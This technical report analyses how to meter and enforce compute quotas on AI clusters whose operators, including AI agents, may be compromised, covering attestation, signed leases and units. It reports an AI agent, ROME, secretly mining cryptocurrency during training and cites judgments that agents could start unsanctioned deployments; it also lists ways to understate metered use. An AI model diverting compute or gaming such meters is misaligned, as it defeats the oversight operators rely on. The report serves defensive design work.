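# Compute quotas and metering for AI clusters whose operators may be compromised

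## What a compute quota is and who could defeat it

A compute quota is a limit on how much work a person, team or program may run on a shared computing cluster in a given period. On AI clusters, the usual unit is the accelerator-hour, which is the use of one accelerator (a chip for AI computation, such as a graphics processing unit, or GPU) for one hour. A team with a quota of 10,000 accelerator-hours a month could run 100 accelerators for 100 hours, then would have to wait for the next month or ask for more. Enforcing a quota requires a meter, a component that counts how much each holder has used.

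Compute quotas mostly exist to share an expensive cluster fairly, and a simple design is good enough for that. Administrators set the limits in a database, their software counts usage, and they can change both the limits and the count. This design depends on trusting the cluster's operators, meaning any person, account or program with administrative power over it, including AI agents. If a thief takes over an operator's account, or an AI agent with such an account starts to pursue something nobody asked for, the quota still limits everyone else but not the thief or the agent. No single published standard appears to define a quota that would work in these cases, though several documents cover parts of the problem.

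### The parts of an AI cluster

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides an AI data centre into four zones. NIST took public comments on the draft until 25 September 2026.

The computing zone contains the hosts: servers that each carry several accelerators together with an ordinary processor and an operating system. Training a large model takes more chips than fit in one server, and the chips have to exchange partial results constantly, so fast links join them up. NVLink, for instance, connects accelerators within a rack, and a network of the InfiniBand type connects hosts in different racks. Some clusters also fit each host with a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and operating system, which staff can manage separately from the host. (Guo and Tomlinson do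 not discuss DPUs, although they do list network-card firmware among the things an attacker might tamper with.)

Training data and finished models sit in the storage zone. People log in through the access zone, which also receives outside requests to finished models. A gateway there can count tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and can cap the rate of requests. A cluster that serves customers may therefore have a second meter that counts tokens rather than chip time.

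The management zone contains the scheduler, the program that queues jobs and assigns each one to particular hosts. Guo and Tomlinson say that clusters resembling scientific supercomputers commonly use Slurm, while Kubernetes is becoming more common elsewhere. The zone also contains account management, logging and monitoring.

Administrators can also reach every host through a separate management network. It connects to the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small processor on each host's motherboard that runs independently of the host's operating system. Administrators can use the BMC to restart a hung machine, change its start-up settings and install new firmware, the low-level software that runs beneath the operating system. The BMC also reports temperature, fan speed and power draw. A busy accelerator draws a lot of power regardless of what the job records contain.

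### One job, from submission to bill

Guo and Tomlinson do not trace a job through to billing, so the example below is inferred from how these parts ordinarily fit together, and its numbers are made up. A team asks for 64 accelerators, on eight hosts with eight each, for 20 hours. It pays for all 1,280 reserved accelerator-hours, whether the chips are busy or idle.

1. A member of the team logs in and submits the job, and the account system confirms that the account belongs to the team. Whoever administers accounts can create new ones, or move one into a team with a bigger quota.
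2. The scheduler looks up the team's limit and its use so far, adds 1,280, and admits the job if the total fits. Both numbers sit in a database that an operator can edit.
3. The scheduler picks eight hosts, and a small helper program on each one starts the work. From here the quota depends on every host running only what the scheduler sent, and an administrator on a host can start programs directly. It also depends on the scheduler having a complete list of hosts. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in today's densest data centres fails daily, sometimes hourly, so a few hosts missing from the list would look normal.
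4. While the job runs, driver software on each host reads how busy the accelerators are, and a monitoring program passes the readings to the management zone. The host's operating system handles those readings on the way, so the host's administrator can change them.
5. The job ends and the scheduler records its start and finish. Suppose one host failed along the way and the whole job had to repeat two hours of work. That adds 128 accelerator-hours, and somebody has to decide whether the team pays for them. An operator who can write off hours as failures can write off any hours.
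6. A billing program multiplies the recorded hours by a price. It reads the scheduler's records, so a job that left no record leaves no line on the bill.

The limit, the running total, the job history and the bill all come from one database. If someone alters it carefully, the four will still agree, so an auditor who compares them will find nothing wrong.

### Moving the limit and adding a second check

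There are three changes that would make the arrangement sturdier, and each deals with a different weakness in the list above.

Edge enforcement means applying the limit where the compute is used, on the host or the accelerator, instead of at the central scheduler. A host that holds its own copy of the limit can block work beyond it even when the scheduler sends that work. (Schedulers have quota features of their own, but those act at the centre.)

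Out-of-band allocation means granting quotas through a channel that the cluster's operators do not control and that the work itself does not use. A quota issuer, the party that decides and signs allocations, sends each host or accelerator a lease, which is a signed permission to use a stated amount of compute until a stated time. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the cryptographic signature, but anyone can check it, so an operator who edits the amount in a lease invalidates the lease. Engineers, including Guo and Tomlinson, also call the BMC network "out-of-band" because it runs apart from the host's operating system. But the cluster's operators run that network, so a quota sent over it would still pass through a channel they control.

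The third change is a backstop, a separate check that relies on different components and catches use that the edge let through. A second program that reads the same database adds very little. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to encryption. It requires two encryption devices from different suppliers in series on each link between facilities, so that a flaw in only one supplier's device does not open the link. The standard contains no quota scheme, so it applies to metering only by analogy.

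All of this still requires trust. Edge enforcement is only as reliable as the software at the edge, and a remote issuer cannot see whether a given host still runs the version it approved.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation addresses that gap by having the hardware sign a statement of which software or firmware the machine is running.

During manufacture, the maker puts a secret key into the chip, for example by burning it into tiny fuses, and publishes what others need to check signatures made with that key. When the chip starts up, a hardware root of trust (a component that nobody can alter after manufacture) computes and stores a cryptographic fingerprint of each piece of firmware before that piece runs. Later, a remote verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, which stops anyone from replaying an old answer. The chip signs the number together with the fingerprints and returns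 the result. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved versions. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the verifier can do all this without trusting the host, which only carries the messages.

With attestation, a quota issuer could withhold a lease until the accelerator or DPU has shown that it runs the approved metering firmware. Attestation does not show that the firmware is free of bugs, however, and it cannot reveal an undeclared rack of accelerators, because it covers only machines that take part.

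### Five levels of compromise

How much protection a design needs depends on what the adversary already controls. The five levels below are ordered from least control to most. They are a working classification that neither NIST nor the SL5 standard uses. They help identify which readings can still be trusted at each level, because a backstop check has to rely on those.

### Level 1: a stolen user account or a misbehaving AI agent

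Here the adversary has stolen an ordinary user's access and has no administrative power. The systems that the cluster's staff run, including the scheduler, its database and the hosts' operating systems, can still be trusted. An ordinary quota works fairly well, since the thief can use only what remains of the victim's allocation. Only the information that the user supplies, such as the job's name and declared purpose, becomes unreliable.

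That weakness showed in the case of ROME, an agent being built by a research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), the team found the agent attempting to mine cryptocurrency during training, without any instruction to do so, and internal security alarms went off. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes actual mining, on GPUs that the team had allocated to the agent's training. If that is right, a count of reserved accelerator-hours would have matched the plan, because the team had already reserved those chips. A quota limits only the amount of compute, whatever the holder does with it. The firewall of Alibaba's cloud service, which filters network traffic, raised the alarm when it recorded a burst of policy violations. The firewall was separate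 from the training job, so it served as a backstop check in the sense defined above.

A single agent diverting chips it already has is a minor problem. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, judged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 could plausibly have started small deployments that ran without human knowledge or permission, though not highly robust ones. Such a deployment would need a source of accelerator-hours.

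Agents also blur the boundary of this level. Guo and Tomlinson count them among the insiders of a data centre, next to employees, contractors and administrators who might abuse their access. An agent that writes code under a user's account belongs here. An agent that repairs hosts or manages the queue is an operator, and if it misbehaves the damage starts higher up. (The insider aims that Guo and Tomlinson list are model theft, data poisoning, data leakage and sabotage. Taking compute is not on the list, which says something about how little attention it has had.)

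### Level 2: administrator access on one host

An adversary with full control of one host's operating system can run programs there that the scheduler never sent. Nothing that operating system reports can then be trusted, including its list of running programs and its accelerator utilization figure.

The rest of the cluster is still sound, though, which limits the loss. A host with eight accelerators can supply at most 5,840 accelerator-hours in a 730-hour month. Readings from outside the host's operating system are still useful. These come from the network switches, the DPU if the host's administrator has no rights over it, and the BMC, which reports power draw over the management network. The scheduler's records are also intact, so a host drawing full power with no job would stand out.

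It is less clear whether the accelerator's own counters would stay reliable on a compromised host. Thiergart and colleagues require the accelerator to be a separate security domain whose control over its own memory the host cannot override, even with privileged access. Current chips only partly meet this requirement. The paper notes that on NVIDIA's recent Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected area of the host's main processor, so the accelerator does not control them itself. A meter inside the accelerator needs some of the same independence to withstand a hostile host.

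### Level 3: control of the scheduler and its database

An adversary at this level can defeat the ordinary quota by raising limits, resetting totals and deleting jobs, and the bill will reflect those changes. In many clusters the scheduler's helper program runs with full rights on each host, so control of the scheduler tends to give control of every host's operating system. Readings from other hosts, which remain reliable when only one host is compromised, then fail too. The remaining evidence comes from systems the scheduler cannot reach: firmware in the accelerators, DPUs under separate management, BMC readings if the management network has its own credentials, the switches, and the building's electricity meters. A lease signed by an outside issuer also remains valid evidence of what the issuer allowed.

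Theft at about this level has happened on a large scale. Ray is open-source software that spreads AI work over many machines and acts much like a scheduler for the jobs that run on it. In March 2024, Oligo Security, a firm that sells protection for running software, reported that attackers were taking over Ray clusters that their owners had left open to the internet. The attackers had controlled some of the machines for at least seven months. *ShadowRay*, an entry in the public catalogue of attack campaigns kept by the US non-profit MITRE, dates the activity from September 2023 to March 2024 and lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the sectors hit. According to the entry, Ray's developer disputes that the weakness is a flaw, arguing that Ray is meant only for strictly controlled networks.

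Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, describe a second campaign, in which attackers were using exposed Ray clusters to mine cryptocurrency in November 2025, and possibly since September 2024. Rival groups fought over the same machines. Lumelsky and Elbaz count more than 200,000 exposed Ray servers (230,000 elsewhere in the article), up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. The count covers all servers that anyone could reach. Only a portion were confirmed as vulnerable or already compromised, and some were decoys that researchers run to attract attackers. Lumelsky and Elbaz also work for a firm that sells protection against such attacks. But their finding that attackers ran miners on other people's clusters does not depend on the count.

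On a cluster of NVIDIA A100 accelerators, they found Ray's dashboard showing 0% accelerator use while a process held 23.9 gigabytes of accelerator memory, which they read as a sign of a hidden miner. Billing by that usage figure would have charged nobody for the time. They put the cloud price of an A100 at $3 to $4 an hour. At that price, one hijacked A100 running continuously for the seven months described in the 2024 report would come to about 5,100 accelerator-hours, or between $15,000 and $20,000. This calculation combines figures from two separate campaigns, so it gives a sense of scale and is not an estimate of anyone's loss.

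### Level 4: control of firmware or the DPUs

Firmware matters so much because the other protections run on it. Thiergart and colleagues write that an attacker who can modify an accelerator's firmware can switch off memory isolation, attestation and encryption together. Guo and Tomlinson place firmware tampering among the most significant threats to an AI data centre, partly because it can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk.

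An adversary here rarely controls all the firmware at once, and which measurements it can corrupt depends on which firmware it controls. These distinctions are inference, since neither document discusses metering. Control of the DPUs makes any network limit or traffic count they keep unreliable, but doesn't affect the accelerators' internal counters. Control of the accelerators' firmware compromises those counters but not the DPUs' limits and counts. Control of the BMCs makes the power readings unreliable, and because BMCs can install firmware on the host, it may also give the adversary control of other parts. A designer would therefore want separate signing keys and separate staff for each kind of firmware. If one team can update all of them, an adversary who compromises that team can defeat both the backstop check and the edge meter.

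Attestation remains useful at this level under two conditions. First, the root of trust and the secret key must sit in hardware that the altered firmware cannot reach, which is why Thiergart and colleagues ask for a dedicated secure element for keys. The altered firmware can then stop the chip from answering but cannot produce a valid answer with approved fingerprints. Second, the verifier must treat a missing answer as a failure. If a quota issuer assumes that a host that has stopped attesting is merely broken and keeps renewing its leases, attestation no longer protects the quota.

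The miners in the Ray campaigns wanted money and had easier targets than firmware, so the reason to defend this level is mainly stronger adversaries. Thiergart and colleagues consider such adversaries in version 0.1 of a standard from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose working groups include security engineers from AI companies. "SL5" is the highest security level in a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. The standard assumes a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable states, equivalent to about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with up to $1 billion. The routes of attack it considers include insiders, tampered supplies, physical intrusion and network attack. It also treats a misaligned AI model, which might sabotage research or copy itself out, as a distinct form of insider threat, but version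 0.1 contains no measures specific to it.

On their account, such an adversary wants the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the research behind the model, and its inputs and outputs. Their main case is a company close to automating its own AI research. They do not list stolen accelerator-hours among the assets, and a state with $1 billion to spend could buy a great many. The assumption still applies to quotas, because an adversary able to replace firmware to steal a model could also use the cluster while it was there, and a quota meter running on that firmware would not record that use.

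### Level 5: the operating organisation is the adversary

At the last level, the organisation that runs the cluster intends to exceed a quota set from outside, for example by a regulator, a parent company or a treaty body, so nobody inside can be assumed to want the quota to hold. The organisation hires the administrators, owns the building, can physically open the servers, and may have another site that it has not disclosed.

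Both documents are less useful here. In the SL5 standard the organisation is the defender, and one of its own security officers certifies its facilities. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Guo and Tomlinson come closer by describing a three-way "Trust Dilemma" among users, model owners and data-centre operators, none of whom can assume the others will behave well. The remedy they discuss, confidential computing, keeps data encrypted and isolated in special hardware while it is in use, so that the operator cannot read it. This protects a customer's secrets but does not by itself stop an operator from running more work than somebody else allowed.

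The components that can still be trusted are those that another party controls. These include the issuer's own ledger of signed leases and possibly the accelerator's firmware. Under the SL5 requirements, a chip accepts only firmware signed by its manufacturer, so even the chip's owner cannot replace the meter without the manufacturer's key. This assumes that nobody attacks the chip physically, and Thiergart and colleagues observe that commercial chip makers leave physical attacks out of their threat models. Someone who could modify the chip during manufacture would get past every later protection. Other evidence from outside the operator's control includes the electricity supplier's records, chip sales records, and instruments that inspectors install and seal themselves.

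Even with all of these, an outsider would need a way to combine them into a verdict. Proposals for verifying AI treaties rely on compute accounting for this, which means showing that declared uses add up to nearly all the compute a cluster could have supplied. Neither NIST's draft nor the SL5 standard documents an organisation cheating on its own allocation, but this is weak reassurance because few organisations have yet had an allocation that an outsider set and measured.

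## Counting accelerator time and counting network packets

A quota needs a unit, and the examples so far have used the accelerator-hour. Clusters also count accelerators' busy time, the arithmetic operations they perform, and the tokens that finished models serve. These counts can differ by a factor of a hundred, so a limit in one unit may be very loose in another.

### Reserved time and busy time

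Reserved time is the easiest to count, since a meter needs only a list of accelerators and a clock, but it is a poor measure of the work done. In *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) recorded activity inside 319 accelerators on a university research cluster ten times a second. Over ten days in autumn 2024, the cluster ran at 29% of its compute capacity, and half the jobs averaged under 5%, even though users waited a median of nearly two hours for a single accelerator and about two days for several at once.

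*Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) examines an earlier stage, between getting a machine and starting work. In 40 million records that Alibaba released from its clusters, 52.7% of the jobs never became ready to compute, although they had been placed on a machine with enough accelerators. Each record counts equally, whether the job failed within a minute or hung for a week, so these jobs did not necessarily take up half the accelerator time.

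A team that pays by the hour could reasonably object to being charged for idle time. This matters less for a quota that has to work even if the operator is dishonest, because the reserved hours still limit how much an accelerator can do. The bigger problem is that an operator can use the idle capacity for undeclared work. On the university cluster, somebody running a second program alongside the declared jobs could have used much of the idle 71% without adding any reserved hours.

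Busy time, which common tools display as "GPU utilization", is a poor measure of work. According to *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026), that figure is the share of time in which the accelerator is running any program at all, so a program stalled on memory or waiting for other accelerators also counts as busy. Sheinberg and colleagues ran an endless loop on an NVIDIA A100, which has 108 blocks of arithmetic units, and varied how many blocks the loop occupied. The standard tool can show 100% with only one block working. A quota in busy hours would therefore count two jobs equally even if one did a hundred times as much work.

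The busy-time figure can also be far too low, as it was on the hijacked Ray cluster, where it read 0%. It is probably most useful for finding abandoned jobs. On the university cluster, fully idle jobs held 2.8% of the reserved time, mostly in reservations longer than eight hours.

### Arithmetic operations

The EU measures the size of a training run in arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the EU's AI Act applies to developers of large models, and an annex covers the arithmetic. One of the two methods that the European Commission describes there starts from the hardware:

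operations = accelerators × seconds × peak rate × utilization

The peak rate is the accelerator's theoretical maximum number of operations per second. Utilization should mean the fraction of that peak that the job achieved. The annex refers only to the average percentage of GPU utilization, and a developer who used the percentage of time the GPU was busy would get a much larger result.

In 24 hours, 1,000 accelerators, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second (roughly that of an NVIDIA H100) and 40% utilization, perform 1,000 × 86,400 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 operations, or about 3.5 × 10²². The Commission estimates that training a language model with 3.8 billion parameters takes 7.5 × 10²² operations, which this cluster would perform in a little over two days.

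A well-run job can realistically reach 40% of its accelerators' peak operation rate. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38% to 43% for the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 on H100s, and the Commission's examples assume 50%. Ordinary use is lower. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, report that training on a collection of NVIDIA's large internal clusters averaged about 20% over two weeks, against the 35% to 50% that they consider healthy. The figure was available for only about a fifth of the workloads. At 20% to 50% of peak, the same 24,000 accelerator-hours amount to between 1.7 and 4.3 × 10²² operations.

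Training software can also miscalculate utilization by accident. For one job on 288 accelerators, the software calculated 54%, while the chips' counters indicated 26%. The software had assumed that part of the model worked on vectors four times longer than they were, so it overcounted the operations about threefold.

Pedersen and colleagues propose estimating utilization from the counters instead. They multiply the share of clock cycles in which the accelerator's matrix units are active by the clock speed as a fraction of its maximum. If the units are active in 60% of cycles and the clock runs at 1,350 MHz out of a possible 1,830, utilization is about 44%. On controlled matrix multiplications, the method came within 1 to 3 percentage points of the true value. Results were noisier on 608 real jobs, where the correlation with self-reported utilization was 0.53, rising to 0.78 after the team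 excluded 82 jobs with known counting errors. The abstract gives the 0.78 figure alongside the full count of 608 jobs. The method measures only matrix arithmetic, which is nearly all the arithmetic in a language model. It would barely detect a cryptocurrency miner, which works mostly with integers.

An operator trying to stay under a limit in operations would want to report low utilization. The simplest defence is to assume 100% utilization for everyone, which in the example gives 8.6 × 10²² operations, 2.5 times the real work. The quota issuer then needs reliable values only for the number of accelerators, the time and the peak rate. This makes the limit one on reserved time, weighted by chip speed. This is an inference from the formula, not a Commission recommendation.

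The Commission wrote its rules to test whether a run crosses a threshold, and they would be loose for a quota. It accepts a 30% error margin, which in the example equals about seven hours of the whole cluster's time. It also lets developers leave out model evaluations and exploratory experiments. If a quota had the same exemptions, an operator could avoid counting other work by relabelling it as one of these.

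The other method estimates operations from the model, as roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. This is a good cross-check on a declared run because it does not use the cluster's records, though the developer still supplies both numbers. It does not help with undeclared runs. The EU Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* compares the two methods and discusses the difficulty of verifying both declared and undeclared runs.

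### Tokens served

A token meter at the gateway misses training altogether, along with any use that bypasses the gateway.

Tokens also vary in how much computation they require. For dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, a common rule of thumb is about two operations per parameter per token. By that rule, a token from a model with 100 billion parameters takes ten times as much computation as one from a model with 10 billion. Tokens are therefore a poor unit for limiting what a cluster does, though they are a sensible one for billing customers, who are paying for answers.

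### Putting unlike chips on one scale

Metering by time treats an hour on one accelerator as roughly equal to an hour on another. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and an older A100 at 312 trillion, so a mixed cluster needs conversion factors.

The easiest way to convert between chip types is by peak rate. For a mixed group of chips, the European Commission averages the peaks, weighted by the number of chips of each type. Administrators of clusters that run Slurm can set their own billing weights. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a scheme in which an A100-hour counts as five units and an hour on one processor core counts as one. It also describes a unit from DataCanvas, a Chinese company, equal to 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second sustained for an hour. In May 2026 the exchange operator CME Group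 and the data firm Silicon Data announced compute futures based on one H100 running for one hour, with fixed coefficients for other chips.

Li and colleagues at KunlunMeta argue that peak rate is not enough. Their unit, the D-PIN SCU, scores each chip relative to an H100. Arithmetic speed counts for 35% of the score, memory bandwidth for 25%, memory capacity for 20%, the speed of links to other chips for 15% and energy efficiency for 5%. An H100 scores 1. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed but more and faster memory, and scores 1.26 based on its datasheet. They then reduce a server's score for imperfect links between chips, overheating, faults and work already running. A server with eight fully linked H100s starts at 7.6 instead of 8.

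The weak point is the source of the final scores. For several chips, Li and colleagues publish one score computed from datasheets and another from the company's internal benchmarks, which outsiders cannot recompute. For AMD's MI300X, the datasheet score is 1.55 and the benchmark score is 0.89, while peak rate alone would give 1.32. A quota of 1,000 H100-hours would therefore allow about 650 hours on an MI300X under the datasheet score, 1,120 under the benchmark score, or 760 under peak rate alone.

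The benchmark scores put the NVIDIA and AMD chips below their datasheet values and two Chinese chips, the Ascend 910B and the Muxi C500, about 45% above theirs. Li and colleagues take this gap as evidence that datasheets cannot measure what a chip delivers, but it is equally consistent with a poor benchmark. They make no claim about the cause and write that the internal calibration records would have to establish it. Their validation rests on ten servers and the company's own operating records, so it shows that the bookkeeping is consistent but is not an independent test.

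A quota holder could exploit a scale like this in several ways, such as by mixing two kinds of peak speed. Chip makers often advertise a peak that assumes "sparse" data, in which half the numbers are zero and the chip skips them. This doubles the H100's figure from 989 to 1,979 trillion operations per second. Li and colleagues show that the choice between sparse and dense figures makes no difference if the whole table follows one convention. But if the table lists the sparse figure for the reference chip and dense figures for the holder's chips, the arithmetic part of the holder's charge halves.

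A holder could also declare only half the operations in a job by running it in 8-bit arithmetic but putting the 16-bit peak into the formula. An H100 peaks at about 1,978 trillion operations a second in 8-bit, twice its 16-bit rate, and the Commission counts all operations equally, regardless of precision. If the quota counts only arithmetic, a holder can also move memory-intensive work to an H200 and use quota at the same rate as on an H100.

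All of these tricks lower the count, but Li and colleagues designed a defense against the opposite fraud, in which the owner of a server in a compute market gains by claiming more capacity than the server has. Their verifiers send each server short test computations with a deadline. Li and colleagues calculate how often to test so that cheating is unprofitable. The probability of a test times the probability that it catches the cheat times the penalty must be at least the gain from cheating. For a 20% exaggeration, 90% detection and the loss of a year's revenue, a testing probability of about 0.06% is enough. If the cheat risks only a small deposit, the required probability rises to between 5% and 50%.

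An operator under a quota gains by understating its compute use. A speed test shows only that a server is at least as fast as declared, and an operator can make a much faster server respond slowly. The deductions for heat and faults have a similar flaw because they rely on readings from the server, and every false report of an overheating chip lowers the charge. Li and colleagues also cap the bill at a server's capacity multiplied by the time elapsed, which catches invented hours but not unrecorded ones. For a quota on a compromised operator, charging at the datasheet peak without deductions is less precise but safer.

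### Time and packets, point by point

Computers send data in packets, which network equipment can count and limit. Such limits have long been used on networks, and they are an appealing model for limiting compute.

A packet has to leave the sender's machine and cross switches that somebody else may run, and those switches can count or drop it without the host's help. Accelerator time is used entirely inside a device, in a server that the operator controls, so the count has to come from that device or from an indirect sign such as power draw. This difference is the best argument for counting packets, but it is much weaker if the same administrators run the switches.

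A switch can read a packet's size when it arrives and decide at once whether it fits the sender's allowance, but a job's run time isn't known until the job ends. On the university cluster, only about 20% of requested run times were within a factor of two of the actual ones, and 34% of jobs reached their time limit. A quota system can deduct the requested time in advance and return the unused part when the job ends, which makes that part unavailable until then. It can also deduct time as the job runs and stop the job when the allowance runs out.

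A third approach sets priority by past use. NVIDIA's *Ensuring Balanced GPU Allocation in Kubernetes Clusters with Time-Based Fairshare* describes a scheduler that tracks use over a window, one week by default, and gives lower priority to teams that have taken more than their share of spare capacity. It measures use against the capacity of the whole cluster, so a team is not penalized for running on accelerators that would have stood idle. This is sensible among colleagues, but it would also spare a thief, who would prefer to run on idle accelerators.

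When a switch drops a packet, the sender usually resends it within a fraction of a second. When a quota stops a training job, the job loses all progress since its last checkpoint (a saved copy of its progress). For a job on 1,000 accelerators with an hour-old checkpoint, that is 1,000 accelerator-hours. A network limit can therefore be strict from moment to moment, but jobs probably need some warning before a compute limit stops them.

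Unused accelerator time cannot be stored. A team that saves its allowance keeps permission to use accelerators later, but the cluster gains no extra capacity to meet that demand. If every team on a 1,000-accelerator cluster holds back half its monthly allowance until the last week, they will then request 365,000 accelerator-hours, and the cluster can supply only 168,000. Quotas can also make jobs wait while capacity sits unused. *DeepShare* (2026) reports that on a university cluster with fixed monthly quotas, groups used up their quotas in daytime bursts and jobs queued behind the limit, although average compute use over the week was only 19.8%. Allowances that expire weekly or daily would reduce hoarding and limit how much compute a thief could collect from a stolen account. Unused network capacity is also lost, and the main difference is that a queue of packets drains in milliseconds,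 while a backlog of training jobs can take weeks to clear.

### What packet counts can bound

Suppose a stolen accelerator runs a language model and sends out 1,000 tokens a second at 4 bytes each. That is 32 kbit/s, or about one part in 12 million of a 400 Gbit/s link. By the rule of thumb above, a model with 100 billion parameters does about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to produce each second of that output, or 50 billion operations for every byte sent. A cap set at one hundred-thousandth of the link's capacity would still let 125 such streams through, so no practical traffic limit could replace a compute quota here.

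Packet counts give an upper bound on how much data leaves the cluster. One terabyte of model weights would take 20 seconds to send over a 400 Gbit/s link at full speed, and nearly eight years at 32 kbit/s.

Packet quotas also limit how tightly hosts can work together. Accelerators training one model constantly exchange partial results, and Li and colleagues use a standard performance model to show when this slows them down. In the model, a group of accelerators runs at the lower of two rates: its peak rate, or its communication bandwidth multiplied by the number of operations the job does per byte exchanged. For eight H100s joined by fast links in a ring, the two rates are equal at about 1,900 operations per byte. If the bandwidth is cut to a hundredth, a job that does 1,900 operations per byte runs at 1% of the peak rate.

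A limit on traffic between hosts, like those that bandwidth enforcement systems apply, could greatly slow a large training run but would not affect a job that fits inside one host. Developers can also weaken the limit's effect by redesigning training so that hosts exchange data less often.

### Is processing the easier one to allocate?

Briscoe and Sridharan (2012) took the opposite view in *Network Performance Isolation in Data Centres using Congestion Exposure (ConEx)*, a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body. They wrote that processing power, memory and storage are "relatively simple to allocate", and thought the network was harder because it is spread across many machines. They had cloud computing in mind, where each customer rents virtual machines and the hypervisor, the software underneath, divides the physical server among them.

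Their network limit also sits in the hypervisor, and it counts congestion instead of traffic. If one customer has a 1 Gbit/s link to itself and 0.002% of its bits meet congestion, its congestion rate is 20 kbit/s. When a second customer joins, each slows to 500 Mbit/s and the congested share doubles, so each still causes 20 kbit/s. A customer's average rises when it is active on busy links for more of the time. This is a good unit for sharing a network fairly, since sending at full speed over an empty link harms nobody.

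All of this assumes that the customer is the one who might cheat, and that the operator, who owns the hypervisor, wants an accurate count. If the operator is compromised, processor time is no longer easy to limit, because the limit is set in software the operator can change and no outsider can see the processor working. Packets can be counted more reliably, provided that someone else runs a switch on the path. Briscoe and Sridharan's own network limit would fail if the hypervisor were compromised. Counting congestion would also do little to catch a thief, who could copy a model's weights out over an empty link at night and cause almost no congestion.

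This view is out of date even for honest operators, because a large training job is now as spread out as the network was. Li and colleagues cite an Alibaba study of 155,410 accelerators, some of which sat idle because they were scattered across machines or lacked matching processors. The allocation rate was only 68% until Alibaba changed its scheduling.

Packets are easier to police from outside, but a compute quota still has to count accelerator time, which is harder to count reliably. Other goals need other units, and a cluster may well need several meters at once. The pairings of goals and units below are a judgement based on the comparisons above.

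| Goal | Unit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cap what a team or a compromised operator can run | Reserved accelerator-hours, weighted by each chip's datasheet peak | Overstates real work and misses accelerators left off the list |
| Judge whether a training run passed a legal threshold | Arithmetic operations | Depends on reported utilization and on what counts as training |
| Find inefficient jobs | Operations as a share of peak, from the chip's counters | Misses work other than matrix arithmetic |
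| Find abandoned jobs | Busy time | Can show 100% with one block of 108 working |
| Bill customers for a model's answers | Tokens served | Misses training and any use that bypasses the gateway |
| Slow the theft of model weights or data | Bytes leaving the cluster | Does not reflect the work done inside |
| Keep separate hosts from joining in one large training run | Bytes passing between hosts | Does not affect jobs that fit in one host |
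| Share a busy network fairly | Congestion caused | Ignores traffic on empty links |

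## Issuing allocations from outside the cluster

In out-of-band allocation, the quota issuer decides how many units each holder gets and uses signed leases to send that decision to the machines that enforce it.

The closest published model is offline licensing, in which an AI chip stops computing unless it has an unused, signed permission from a regulator. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that chip makers could deliver as a firmware update. It was meant to disable stolen and smuggled chips, so the adversary is whoever holds the chip. A company could use much the same procedure to hold its own cluster's operators to a quota. This adaptation and its worked examples are this report's inferences.

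### From request to renewal

Suppose a team wants 60,000 accelerator-hours for the coming month.

1. The team sends the issuer a request with the amount, the purpose and the ID numbers of the accelerators. In Petrie's design a chip owner can do this by email or through a web portal, which also works for chips with no network connection. The issuer has to treat the request as an unverified claim, since a thief or a misbehaving AI agent could have written it.
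2. Several people approve the month's total, each from a computer that the cluster's operators do not administer.
3. The issuer's signing system divides the total into leases, each for a particular accelerator, and signs them with a secret key.
4. The leases travel to the cluster. Petrie suggests that chip makers distribute them from their existing servers. A chip maker, or a cluster operator who carried the leases, could then delay one but could not forge it. A separate channel is still worth having, because an operator who can block deliveries can halt the cluster, and a job that fills a shared network could hold up renewals by accident.
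5. The device checks the lease. Petrie's chip verifies that the licence names that chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, that the amount is plausible, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
6. The device records the serial number in memory that the owner cannot rewrite, adds the amount to its balance and deducts from the balance as work runs. Petrie counts clock cycles, and the example licence allows 10¹⁵ of them. An accelerator running at 1,830 MHz would use that up in a little over six days.
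7. When the balance reaches zero or the lease's end time passes, the device stops work. To revoke an allocation, the issuer simply stops renewing it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, explains why this is better than a shutdown command: no signal reliably reaches a chip that somebody has shielded or disconnected.
8. Shortly before the lease ends, the device asks for the next one. The issuer checks that the month's total still has room and that nobody has revoked it.

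The device in steps 5 to 8 could be the accelerator itself, a DPU or a program on the host, and later sections compare them.

### Approval by several people

If one person can approve an allocation, a thief needs to compromise only that person. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators, or some fraction of them such as two-thirds, to sign each licence. Requiring only a fraction allows licences to be issued when some regulators are ill or asleep.

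Suppose each approver has a 1% chance per year of having their key stolen and is unreachable 5% of the time. With a single approver, the chance of forged allocations is 1% per year, and genuine allocations are blocked 5% of the time. Requiring any two of three approvers lowers these figures to about 0.03% and 0.7%. Requiring all three makes forgery even less likely but blocks genuine allocations 14% of the time.

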